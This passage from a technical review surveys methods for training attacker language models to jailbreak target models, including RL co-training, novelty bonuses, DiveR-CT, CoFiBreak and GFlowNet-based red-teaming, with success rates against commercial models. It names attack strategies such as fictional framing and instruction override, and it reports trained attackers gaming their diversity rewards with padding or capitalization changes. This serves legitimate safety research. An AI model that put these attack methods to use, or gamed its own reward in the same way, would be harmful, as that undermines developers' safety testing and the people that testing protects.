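Tava's three co-training runs each had 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and then one to the target in each round. Several precautions made extreme or misleading updates less likely, including a limit on how much an update could benefit from changing a token's probability and a correction for GRPO's known tendency to favour long outputs.

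After each update, the attacker generated eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours outside its training set. Tava calculated the average cosine distance between attacks on the same behaviour, then divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. This ratio, called Attack Diversity Retention, is 1 if the attacks are as spread out as before training and 0.75 if they have lost a quarter of their spread.

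Before training began, Tava set a criterion for a meaningful decline. The ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75. The attacker also had to have become more successful while still producing valid attacks, so that a broken attacker wouldn't count as a narrow one. Separate checks after rounds 4, 8 and 12 gave these results:

| Run | Round | Share of spread kept | Share kept at similar lengths | First-attempt success |
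|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 42% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 92% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 38% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 58% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 35% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 77% |

The success rates are measured against the original target, so they show how the attacker improved, unaffected by changes in the target. All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In run 1, the interval at round 8 missed the threshold by only 0.004.

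The spread rose before it fell in both runs. In run 1, it reached 1.41 times its original value after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. A team that measured diversity only at this stage would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied. A single measurement can also mislead later in training. In run 1, the spread recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again.

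Part of the decline reflects longer attacks. By the last update, attacks were 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times their starting length in the three runs. To measure the shares kept among attacks of similar length, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by average length and compared the trained and untrained attackers within each band.

The correction is incomplete because the top length band has no upper limit. In runs 1 and 3, that band held at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs during the second half of training, and lengths within it could still differ a lot. Run 2 is better evidence that length isn't the main cause, since its attacks became only 16% longer but it still lost about as much spread as the others. After the correction, each confidence interval at round 12 extended slightly above 0.75 but stayed well below 1, so the data support some decline at similar lengths more strongly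 than they support a loss of at least a quarter.

Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 0% of the untrained attacker's successes to 14% in the first three training batches of each run and 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content in another form such as a translation or list, fell from 65% to 53% and then 16% over the same stages.

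The 0% comes from only 20 successes. A family that made up 10% of successes would be missing from a sample that small about 12% of the time, so the untrained attacker may have used hypothetical framing successfully too. The later shares come from 541 and 5,616 successes, which makes the rise from 14% to 63% much more reliable. Longer attacks don't explain the rise, because hypothetical framing became more common among short, medium and long attacks.

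After the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in run 1. In run 3, it made up 32%, with 30% for harmless-looking backstories, 19% for format transformation and 17% for attempts to override earlier instructions. The spread of attacks on each behaviour shrank by nearly the same proportion in both runs, although a count of attack families would make run 3 look much more varied.

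The share of near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95) rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%, but none of the runs collapsed onto a single prompt. Most attacks still differed in wording, though this measure doesn't count how many used the same template.

No person checked the family labels or audited the successes, so the attacker may have learned partly what the judge tends to mark as harmful. If the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags fictional answers more often than others, that alone would make hypothetical framing more common.

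The decision to stop at round 12 also came after Tava saw that all three runs had fallen below the threshold at update 22. Because the measurement fluctuates, stopping after a low reading can exaggerate a decline. The final checks used newly drawn attacks, but between 47% and 74% of their texts also appeared in the sample from the last update. The test behaviours set aside for a final evaluation were not used.

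All three runs used the same reward, training schedule and precautions, so the experiment can't identify which of these caused the decline. A run with a fixed target would help isolate the effect of co-training, and a run that rewarded variety would show whether the decline was preventable. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against a fixed GPT-4.1 also came to use a narrower range of attacks, which suggests that an attacker can collapse even when its target doesn't change.

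## Adding a novelty bonus to the reward

A novelty bonus discourages repetition by adding a second term to the reward, so that unusual prompts earn more than familiar ones:

total reward = s(x) + w n(x)

Here s(x) is the success reward for prompt x, n(x) measures how much x differs from a set of other prompts, and w is a weight the testers choose.

Suppose a familiar attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.05 for novelty, while a new one scores 0.6 and 0.5. With a novelty weight of w = 0.5, the familiar attack gets a higher reward, 0.925 against 0.85. With w = 1, the new attack gets a higher reward, 1.1 against 0.95. The two rewards are equal when 0.9 + 0.05w = 0.6 + 0.5w, so the new attack is favoured once w exceeds about 0.67.

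But this only reverses the preference. If the two novelty scores never changed, the attacker would collapse onto the new attack instead. To keep both attacks, each attack's novelty score has to fall as the attacker repeats it.

For example, suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 60%, and the distance between their embeddings is 1. The reward is success plus w times novelty, where novelty is the average distance to the other attacks in a large batch. If A makes up a share p of the batch, each copy of A earns 0.9 + w(1 − p) on average and each copy of B earns 0.6 + wp. Training favours whichever earns more, so the shares settle where the two rewards are equal, at p = 0.5 + 0.15/w. With w = 1, the attacker writes A 65% of the time and B 35%. If w is 0.3 or less, B disappears, because even the largest bonus can't make up for its lower success rate.

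A large weight can also make the generator produce more useless attacks. If an attack that never works replaces B, the shares settle at p = 0.5 + 0.45/w, so 5% of the output is useless with w = 1 and 27.5% with w = 2.

GRPO can make the problem worse, because it scores each attack relative to its group. If all 16 attacks on a request fail, their success rewards are equal and their total rewards differ only in novelty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then makes tiny differences in novelty produce scores as large as differences in success would, so the update trains the attacker to write unusual attacks that fail.

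### Comparing prompts within a batch

In the exploit step of their procedure, Casper and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write prompts for the target to continue. The reward combined the classifier's confidence that the continuation was harmful with a bonus based on the cosine distances between the prompts in a batch.

They trained two attackers against GPT-2-xl. On average, the existing toxicity classifier marked 31% of GPT-2-xl's continuations of the attackers' prompts as toxic, compared with fewer than 1% of the sentences GPT-2-xl wrote without a prompt. The team had trained the attackers using its own classifiers, not the existing one, so the attackers had not just found quirks in the team's classifiers. But the team had trained its classifiers on the existing classifier's labels, so all of them may share some mistakes.

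Without the bonus, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the continuations was toxic. The GPT-3 attacker also collapsed without the bonus, repeating one prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

The result for GPT-2-xl is surprising, because an attacker that maximises reward should at least repeat a prompt that works. Perhaps this one settled on a prompt before finding any that worked. When fewer than 1% of ordinary outputs are toxic, an attacker gets little useful feedback early in training, and a novelty bonus can keep it trying new prompts until some succeed. The bonus therefore seems to have improved success as well as variety in this experiment.

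Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some mode collapse remained even with the bonus. They published five randomly chosen successful prompts from each attacker. All five from one of the GPT-2-xl attackers begin with the word "man". Against GPT-3, all five from one attacker begin with "Republicans" and all five from the other begin with "Obama".

Average distance is part of the problem, because it barely rises once there are several modes. If a batch is split evenly among k unrelated modes, a prompt from a new mode has an average distance only about 1/k higher than the rest. With ten modes and w = 1, prompts from an eleventh would earn more reward than the others only if they succeeded almost as often.

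A batch bonus also depends only on the prompts within the batch, so an attacker that writes the same 64 varied prompts in every batch gets the full bonus each time.

### Comparing prompts with the attacker's history

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each prompt with the prompts that the attacker had written earlier in training. They borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards a learning system for reaching unfamiliar situations. With the weights they used, the reward is

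success − 0.001 × KL term − 0.01 × log π(x) − Self-BLEU(x) − similarity(x)

The last two terms measure the word overlap and cosine similarity between x and earlier prompts. Both fall when the attacker writes something new.

The term −log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. With a weight of 0.01, the bonus is 0.007 for a prompt with probability 0.5 and 0.069 for one with probability 0.001. This discourages the attacker from writing the same prompt every time. But an attacker can be quite random while only repeating prompts it has used before, so Hong and colleagues added the two novelty terms.

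Their attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. In two other tasks, it wrote instructions for models tuned to follow them, and an extra penalty discouraged gibberish. The researchers trained each attacker three times and counted every prompt it wrote during training, 100,000 for the reviews and 40,000 for the instructions. They measured variety on sets of 100 successful prompts, so that an attacker with more successes had no advantage.

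With the film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic replies about as often as one trained without novelty terms, but its successful prompts were more varied. With the instruction-following targets, its prompts were more varied and also succeeded more often. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2 added variety, but much less than the novelty terms did. Raising the KL penalty also added variety but made the attacks succeed less often.

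Tests of the separate terms showed that the entropy bonus slightly improved embedding diversity and success but had no effect on Self-BLEU. Adding the novelty terms helped more, and using all three terms gave the greatest variety.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers measured diversity with the same two quantities they had rewarded. An attacker rewarded for low Self-BLEU should end up with low Self-BLEU. Adding the Self-BLEU reward without the cosine term also improved embedding diversity, which is better evidence. The higher success rates on the instruction tasks are better evidence too, since a novelty score can't raise them by itself.

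The prompts themselves suggest a narrower range. Five of the nine published examples against one target, Dolly-v2-7B, concern sex acts or prostitution. The attacker also learned to write incomplete sentences, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of following an instruction.

Hong and colleagues then tested the attacker on Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. A toxicity classifier had found no toxic replies to an existing set of test prompts, but the attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the same classifier marked as toxic. Some of these replies are more odd than harmful. One denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave it a 51% chance of being toxic. Another says that a child can't do anything for a parent, and it scored 85%. The 196 therefore include classifier mistakes, and the paper doesn't report how many of the replies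 human readers considered toxic.

Sixteen people each spent five minutes on the same task, and none found a prompt that scored above 50%. They wrote only 100 prompts in total, so this is weak evidence that the attacker was better at finding failures.

### Batch or history

Hong and colleagues also compared their method with one they attribute to Casper and colleagues. They describe its bonus as rewarding varied replies from the target, whereas Casper and colleagues describe a bonus for varied prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a batch or a history works better. It does suggest that rewarding varied replies is not enough, because the attacker kept sending Dolly similar prompts that drew varied replies.

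With a batch bonus, an attacker can settle on a stable mixture, such as the 65/35 split in the earlier example, and reproduce it in every batch. With a history bonus, each part of that mixture becomes less novel as the record grows, so the attacker has to keep finding new kinds of attack. By the end of training, it may no longer write attacks that worked at the start. A team using a history bonus should therefore save successful prompts as they appear, because sampling only from the final attacker could miss many of them.

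The bonus also depends on whether it uses a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts or its similarity to the nearest one. Suppose the history contains 99 unrelated prompts and one exact copy of the new prompt. The average similarity is only 0.01, so the new prompt is scored as almost entirely novel, while its similarity to the nearest earlier prompt is 1. Averages work better when an attacker repeats itself constantly, because copies then make up much of the history.

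Self-BLEU does detect a single copy, but after 100,000 prompts, most ordinary phrases have already appeared somewhere in the history, so nearly all natural text overlaps with it. The attacker may then earn the bonus more easily with strange wording than with a new idea.

A bonus of either kind can also be too weak to prevent mode collapse. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers trained with methods designed for diversity often still collapse to a few modes, because finding high-reward prompts makes them less likely to explore elsewhere.

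### Comparing prompts with a fixed set

Padmakumar and colleagues tried a third kind of comparison while training their general-purpose attacker. The attacker, based on Qwen3-8B, receives a description of a goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way to disguise the request. A larger model wrote the examples and disguises in advance, producing 36,220 training inputs. The team trained the attacker on 15 goals, such as eliciting insults, and held out six, such as eliciting malware.

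Without a novelty bonus, the best attacker succeeded in 85% of attacks on the training goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On the held-out goals, the rates were 29% and 21%. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the trained attackers, but trained attackers that succeeded more often tended to produce more varied attacks.

To recover the lost variety, the team had the untrained model write one set of reference attacks, then rewarded the attacker for prompts with low average similarity to that set. They weighted success and novelty equally.

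The novelty bonus had very different effects in two configurations. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, and one pass through the training data, attack success fell slightly on the training goals and rose on the held-out ones. The successful attacks also became more varied, even compared with those of the untrained model. The other configuration, which had been the best without the bonus, used Gemma-3-12b-it as both target and judge, and three passes. With the bonus, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals.

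The researchers couldn't explain the collapse but suggest that more tuning might prevent it. They ran each configuration only once, so chance may have contributed. The novelty term's weight is another possible cause. The paper gives the reward for a successful attack as 1.0 in most places but as 0.2 in its description of these runs. If 0.2 is correct, an equally weighted novelty term could easily have outweighed the reward for success.

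Comparing prompts with a fixed set of reference attacks also has a flaw, because an attack far from that set keeps its bonus no matter how often the attacker repeats it. Repeating the highest-scoring prompt therefore remains the best policy. Such a bonus can move the attacker away from the kinds of prompts the untrained model tends to write, but it doesn't stop the attacker from settling on a single new kind.

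When the researchers read the attacks, they had expected the bonus to make them more creative, but they could not identify any new features.

### How attackers raise their novelty scores

An attacker trained with a novelty bonus may learn to raise its novelty score without finding new weaknesses. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports this in attackers trained for prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The paper tested four diversity rewards, some based on wording and some on meaning. The rewards raised measured diversity, but the attackers kept the same strategies and often just changed capital letters or put irrelevant text in front of the attack.

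If a word-overlap measure is case-sensitive, it counts no shared words between an attack and a copy of it in capitals, so the copy scores as novel. A team can prevent this by converting all text to lowercase before scoring.

Irrelevant text is harder to deal with. Suppose an attack has embedding a, and the attacker puts a different unrelated sentence in front of each of two copies, with embeddings u and v. If all three embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the embedding of a combined text is the sum of the embeddings of its parts, the two padded copies have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The distance between them (1 minus the similarity) is also 0.5, even though the attack is identical in both. Real embeddings don't add up this exactly, but a smaller distance can still earn the attacker a bonus.

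Penalties for gibberish don't stop a generator from earning the novelty bonus by adding a new introduction to an old attack, because the added sentences can be fluent. A judge will also score the padded attack highly if it still succeeds. The novelty measure itself therefore has to distinguish a new strategy from an old one with a new introduction.

### Rewarding new strategies

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, first checked what embedding distance picks up. They took attacks on 50 harmful requests, written with various strategies, and compared the embeddings in pairs. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average cosine similarities were:

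| What the two attacks share | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same goal, same strategy | 0.717 |
| Same goal, different strategy | 0.649 |
| Different goal, same strategy | 0.347 |

Changing the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.068, while changing the goal lowers it by 0.370, more than five times as much. With another embedding model and another list of strategies, the effect of the goal is still two to four times as large. A bonus for distance therefore rewards an attacker much more for changing its goal than for changing its strategy.

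When the bonus compares each attack with the whole history, an attack on an unusual goal looks new even if its strategy is already in the history. This is less of a problem when the bonus compares only attacks on the same goal, as within a GRPO group. Even then, the attacks' shared content keeps their similarities high and makes differences in strategy look small.

CoFiBreak trains an attacker to write several messages in advance, which the target receives one at a time. Its diversity reward has a coarse part, based on named strategies, and a fine part, based on embeddings.

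For the coarse part, a language model reads each message and notes which strategies from a fixed list it uses. This gives every attack a set of shares pₖ, such as 20% for one strategy and 80% for another. Averaging these over the successful attacks in the group gives p̄ₖ, and the reward is

−Σ pₖ log p̄ₖ + 0.3 Σ pₖ log pₖ

The first sum is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in the group. The second slightly favours attacks that concentrate on few strategies.

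Suppose a group has eight successful attacks: six use only fiction and two use only translation. Each fiction attack gets −log 0.75, or 0.29, and each translation attack gets −log 0.25, or 1.39. The second sum is zero for all eight. CoFiBreak then subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and, in the main experiment, multiplies by 0.7. Each translation attack gets a bonus of about 1.2 and each fiction attack a penalty of about 0.4.

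An attacker could satisfy the coarse part with one template per strategy, so the fine part rewards differences in characters, settings and formats. Before comparing embeddings, CoFiBreak removes the directions that reveal the goal, as Beutel and colleagues did when they compared styles of attack. Suppose two attacks on the same goal have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number reflects the goal and the second the framing. Their cosine distance is 0.2. Without the first number, they point in opposite directions and the distance is 2, the largest possible.

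The fine reward has two components, each with a weight of 0.21. One is the distance to the most similar successful attack in the group, and the other is the average distance to the nearest attacks stored from earlier steps. Because both use near neighbours, a single close copy is enough to reduce the bonus.

Both parts apply only to attacks whose success score exceeds a threshold, so a failed attack gets no reward for being unusual. CoFiBreak also limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Without that limit, trivial changes within a group of nearly identical attacks could produce large bonuses.

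### What each part of the reward contributes

Song and colleagues retrained the attacker with parts of the reward missing, then had each version write five attacks on each of 30 requests:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No coarse part | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No fine part | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Fine part compares within the group only | 59.3% | 0.223 |
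| Fine part compares with history only | 54.0% | 0.214 |
| Goal left in the embeddings | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| Success threshold of zero | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The threshold had the clearest effect. Setting it to zero produced the most varied attacks, but far fewer of them worked. The other versions' success rates were within about 13 percentage points of the full version's, and with 150 attacks per version, some of these differences could be due to chance.

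The table also directly compares using a group with using a history. The two performed similarly, and using both gave more variety than either alone. However, removing one also halves the total weight on fine differences, so the combination may have done better simply because its bonus was larger.

The researchers also scaled the weights of all the diversity terms together. At about a third of the usual weights, at least one of the five attacks succeeded on every request. This fell to 93% of requests at the usual weights and 73% at about twice the usual weights.

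### Whether CoFiBreak finds more strategies

The best comparison is SEMA, an attacker with the same success reward but no diversity reward. Against the training target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CoFiBreak succeeded at least once in ten tries on 98.8% of the AdvBench requests and SEMA on 97.1%. CoFiBreak's diversity score was 2.1 times SEMA's, but that score uses embedding distances with the goal removed, which is close to what CoFiBreak's training rewarded.

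Song and colleagues therefore also counted strategies, using a list of 397 that were not used in training. They sent both attackers' prompts to three commercial models that neither attacker had trained against, and compared equal numbers of successful attacks. CoFiBreak's successful attacks used 1.9 times as many different strategies as SEMA's on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

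This is much stronger evidence than a higher embedding score, because the list was independent and neither attacker could gain from having more successes. But the count includes every strategy that appears in a successful attack, whether or not it helped. CoFiBreak lets the attacker add a neglected strategy to one message while keeping a strategy that already works in the others. A five-message attack might therefore succeed because of one message and earn its bonus from the other four. This would be a more sophisticated version of the irrelevant text that Wen and colleagues saw. Deleting messages one at a time and rerunning the attack would show how often this happens.

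Success on the commercial models suggests that at least some of the added variety was useful. These are the shares of requests on which each attacker succeeded at least once in ten tries:

| Target and benchmark | CoFiBreak | SEMA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, AdvBench | 71.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, HarmBench | 52.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, AdvBench | 20.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, HarmBench | 35.2% | 23.3% |

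CoFiBreak did better in three of the four comparisons. Its first tries also succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6 (27.9% versus 4.4% on AdvBench), so variety between tries can't be the whole reason. The diversity reward may have helped the attacker discover strategies that work on more models, even if it doesn't use all of them on every request.

The models also failed in different ways. Fictional framing was the most common strategy in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common on the other two. An attacker that uses only one of these strategies could make one model look much safer than another, even when the difference is mainly due to the attacker.

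CoFiBreak is also limited by its fixed list of strategies. A strategy that isn't on the list earns nothing from the coarse part, so training does less to encourage new strategies. The fine part may still reward it as unusual text. Labelling strategies during training also adds some expense, though Song and colleagues put the cost of outside models at only about $24 per run.

### When a bonus is worth adding

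A novelty bonus is most likely to expose new failures when ordinary training gets stuck before it finds many. Ordinary training seems to have got stuck this way in Casper and colleagues' GPT-2-xl experiment and in the instruction tasks of Hong and colleagues, where attackers trained with a bonus also succeeded more often. If the attacker already succeeds on most tries, the bonus mainly changes which successes it produces, and the result depends on what the novelty measure can distinguish. A bonus based on wording encourages new wording, while one based on raw embedding distance also encourages new subjects. New subjects are useful if the attacker chooses its own goals, but not if the testers assign the goals.

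For assigned goals, the best starting point among these methods looks like CoFiBreak's combination of comparing strategies directly, removing the goal from the embeddings and withholding the bonus from failed attacks. The weights should start low, since a third of the usual weight was enough to succeed on all 30 requests in Song and colleagues' test.

A team can check what the bonus has added by taking pairs of successful attacks that score as very different and removing from each whatever the other lacks. If an attack still works without its supposedly new part, that part probably wasn't helping. The team should also train an attacker without the bonus and give both attackers the same number of queries. If the bonus raises the diversity score but the attacker achieves no additional goals, and people reading its successful attacks find no additional strategies, the bonus has probably produced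 only new wording.

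## Success thresholds and sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker trained with a novelty bonus still gets more reward for a reply that scores 0.96 than for one that scores 0.83, so it has some incentive to drop attacks that work only moderately well. Changing the objective can weaken that incentive. DiveR-CT, by Zhao and colleagues, requires a certain level of success and otherwise maximises novelty. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) learn to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximise reward.

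### A required level of success

Zhao and colleagues argue that testers have little reason to prefer a score of 0.96 to one of 0.83. The score is often a classifier's confidence, and a person might find the lower-scoring reply worse. An attacker optimised for the most extreme output discards milder failures that developers also need to fix, and it may learn the quirks of one classifier.

DiveR-CT therefore turns the unsafe score into a constraint. The attacker maximises its novelty terms on the condition that its average score s is at least d. In practice, training maximises

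novelty(x) + λ (s(x) − d)

where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. If d is 0.7 and recent attacks average 0.5, λ rises, which makes success count for more. Once the average exceeds 0.7, λ falls again and novelty takes over. A second multiplier does the same for a constraint on gibberish. Both start at 1 and can't exceed 10.

The constraint applies to the average score, so it doesn't quite match the argument for it. While λ is above zero, an attack that scores 0.96 still earns 0.13λ more than one that scores 0.83. An attacker can also reach an average of 0.7 by mixing near-certain successes with complete failures. Thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%, which suggests that something like this happened. The cutoff for success was 0.5, so if most attacks had scored just above 0.7, nearly all of them would have counted as successes.

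DiveR-CT also changes the novelty term. Hong and colleagues base their bonus on a prompt's average similarity to the whole history. Repetition affects this average less as the history grows, so the attacker can gain reward by repeating one unusual prompt. Suppose 10,000 earlier prompts each have a similarity of 0.1 to that prompt. After 100 repetitions, its average similarity rises only to 0.109. DiveR-CT instead uses the average similarity to the 16 nearest earlier prompts, which reaches 1 after 16 repetitions.

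### Results at matched success rates

In the main experiment, a version of GPT-2 tuned to follow instructions served as both attacker and target. Each attacker wrote 512,000 prompts during training, and Zhao and colleagues ran each setting three times. They matched success rates by lowering the weight on success in the curiosity-driven method, and also tried adding the 16-neighbour novelty term to it. Diversity here covers successful attacks only:

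| Attacker | Success rate | Mean distance | Rescaled Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.4 | 69% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.3 | 44% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| Curiosity-driven with 16 neighbours, weight 0.4 | 48% | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT's attacks became more varied at lower success rates, but the curiosity-driven attacker's hardly did. At the lowest success rates, the new novelty term accounts for a little under half of the difference in Vendi score between the two methods. Most of the rest probably comes from the constraint on success, since replacing the gibberish constraint with an ordinary reward made little difference. At a 69% success rate, however, the curiosity-driven attacks contained a slightly larger share of distinct three-word phrases than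 DiveR-CT's.

Why the constraint helps is less clear. At any moment, DiveR-CT maximises a weighted sum of novelty and success, as the older method does, and a well-chosen fixed weight should in theory lead to much the same policy. The constraint may help because the weight, λ, changes during training. Zhao and colleagues saw the average score swing above and below the threshold throughout training. They believe each swing works as a small reset, in which the attacker drifts away from its current successes and then succeeds again on a new topic. This would increase variety across all the prompts collected during the run, which is how they measured it. A run with λ fixed at its average value would test this explanation.

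An adjustable weight has a clearer advantage when the target changes. Against two safety-tuned Llama models, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate fell sharply at its default weight, while DiveR-CT raised its weight, λ, and kept succeeding. But some of those successes are dubious. In one published example, Llama 3 begins a joke about a customer demanding French fries, and the classifier gives it a toxicity score of 94%.

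To check for this kind of error, the researchers rescored the main experiment's attacks with a classifier that none of the attackers had trained against. The success rate fell most for the attacker trained only for success, and DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate than the curiosity-driven attacker at all three levels.

They also tuned copies of the target on successful attacks from each method, mixed with twice as many ordinary instructions. The copies tuned on DiveR-CT's attacks were the most resistant to three outside sets of attacks. Attacks made up the same proportion of the training data for every method, so the quantity of examples doesn't explain the result. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of varied attacks than a comparison in which one attacker supplies more successes.

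### Sampling in proportion to reward

Researchers introduced GFlowNets in 2021 and have used them to propose varied molecules and biological sequences. An attacker trained as a GFlowNet is meant to generate one prompt twice as often as another if its reward is twice as high.

Suppose there are only three prompts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The rewards add up to 1.8, so the attacker should write the prompts 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. A team that wants to favour high-reward prompts more strongly can first raise the rewards to a power. Raising them to the fifth power changes the shares to about 88%, 12% and 0.4%.

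In general, the requirement is

π(x) = R(x)/Z

where R(x) is the reward, which must be positive, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives

log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) = 0

Training can't satisfy this immediately for every prompt, so it minimises the square of the left side. This is the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

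The trajectory is the sequence of tokens in the prompt, and log π(x) is the sum of their log probabilities. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so log Z is a parameter trained along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt, the attacker's probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Because probabilities add up to 1, the learned Z then equals the true sum of the rewards.

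In the example with three prompts, suppose the attacker writes the best one 70% of the time and the worst one 5% of the time. For the best prompt, the expression inside the square is log(1.8 × 0.7/0.9), or 0.34. This is positive, so the update makes the prompt less common. For the worst prompt, it is log(1.8 × 0.05/0.3), or −1.2, so the update makes that prompt more common. Reward maximisation would move both probabilities the other way.

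The choice of power matters more with real prompts, because useless ones vastly outnumber useful ones. If 1,000 prompts each have a reward of 0.9 and a million each have a reward of 0.01, the useful prompts make up only 8% of the output. If the reward is raised to the fifth power, they make up almost all of it.

### The same target as a KL penalty

The reward that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, gave their GFlowNet is

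R(x) = q(x)^(1/γ) × exp(ℓ(x)/β)

Here q(x) is the probability of the prompt under the starting model, and ℓ(x) is the average logarithm of the judge's score over several replies. The temperature β controls how strongly the attacker prefers high scores. If every reply to a prompt gets the same score s, exp(ℓ/β) equals s^(1/β), so β = 0.2 raises the score to the fifth power.

With γ = 1, the target distribution is q(x) exp(ℓ(x)/β)/Z. This is the optimal policy derived earlier for reward maximisation under a KL penalty of weight β, with the log score ℓ as the reward. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would therefore share that policy's weaknesses, such as keeping the starting ratio between the probabilities of two equally successful attacks.

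The average update is also the same, up to scale, when the current attacker generates all the training prompts. So any gain over a KL-penalised attacker with the same reward must come from how the team trains the GFlowNet and which temperature it uses.

The trajectory-balance loss is valid for any prompt, whatever its source, so the team can keep a replay buffer of earlier prompts and train on them repeatedly. An attack that the current policy almost never generates can then still influence training.

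Lee and colleagues use this freedom extensively. Each training prompt has an equal chance of coming from the replay buffer or from the current attacker. They sample half of the attacker's new prompts at a temperature of 1 and the other half at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2. Their reinforcement learning baselines used the raw score instead of its logarithm, so those baselines had a somewhat different target distribution too.

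### Why the GFlowNet needed retraining

Lee and colleagues tuned GPT-2 Small on 3,003 harmful prompts from existing collections, then trained it as a GFlowNet against five targets, one at a time. It did well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little or no safety tuning. Its success rate was much lower against safety-tuned targets, probably because so few prompts received a high reward.

The balance between success and naturalness was also hard to set. In one example, three prompts got almost the same toxicity score, but their logarithmic naturalness terms were −26, −83 and −88. The first prompt's total reward was therefore more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others, although all three were grammatical. The first prompt was also much shorter, and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. But if naturalness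 has less influence, the attacker may find strange text that fools the classifier.

Their answer was to use the GFlowNet as a search method and train the final attacker separately:

1. During GFlowNet training, save the prompts that pass one threshold for toxicity and another for naturalness.
2. Go back to the attacker as it was before GFlowNet training and train it to imitate the saved prompts, giving each one equal weight.

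All saved prompts therefore count equally, so the final attacker doesn't sample in proportion to reward. This equal weighting is closer to what Zhao and colleagues argued for than their own constraint is. It also resembles how d'Aliberti and colleagues preserved rare solutions.

Retraining took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 hours for the GFlowNet search against Llama-2-7b-chat. It also made the choice of β much less important. Across 11 values of β, the retrained attacker's prompts were both successful and varied, while those from the GFlowNet alone tended to be only one or the other.

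### Success, transfer and safety tuning

The baselines included a model that saw five example attacks in its instructions, the attacker after tuning on the 3,003 prompts, REINFORCE (a basic reinforcement learning algorithm) and Hong and colleagues' novelty bonus. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers against Gemma-2b-it, then sent 1,024 prompts from each to that model and to ten others. These are the shares of prompts that drew a toxic reply from four of the eleven:

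| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Tuning on existing prompts | 4% | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet search only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet search and retraining | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

Relying on one attack is risky. An attacker trained with REINFORCE generated nearly identical prompts that worked almost every time on Gemma-2b-it and Mistral but never on the other nine models. The full method transferred to all ten new targets. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on the commercial model GPT-4o.

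The table also shows how much the retraining contributed, since without it the GFlowNet did worse than an untrained model given five examples on every target shown except Mistral. The GFlowNet's search was still necessary because retraining requires successful prompts for the model to imitate. The researchers found none when they tried to collect them from the novelty-bonus attacker's training run against Llama-2-7b-chat.

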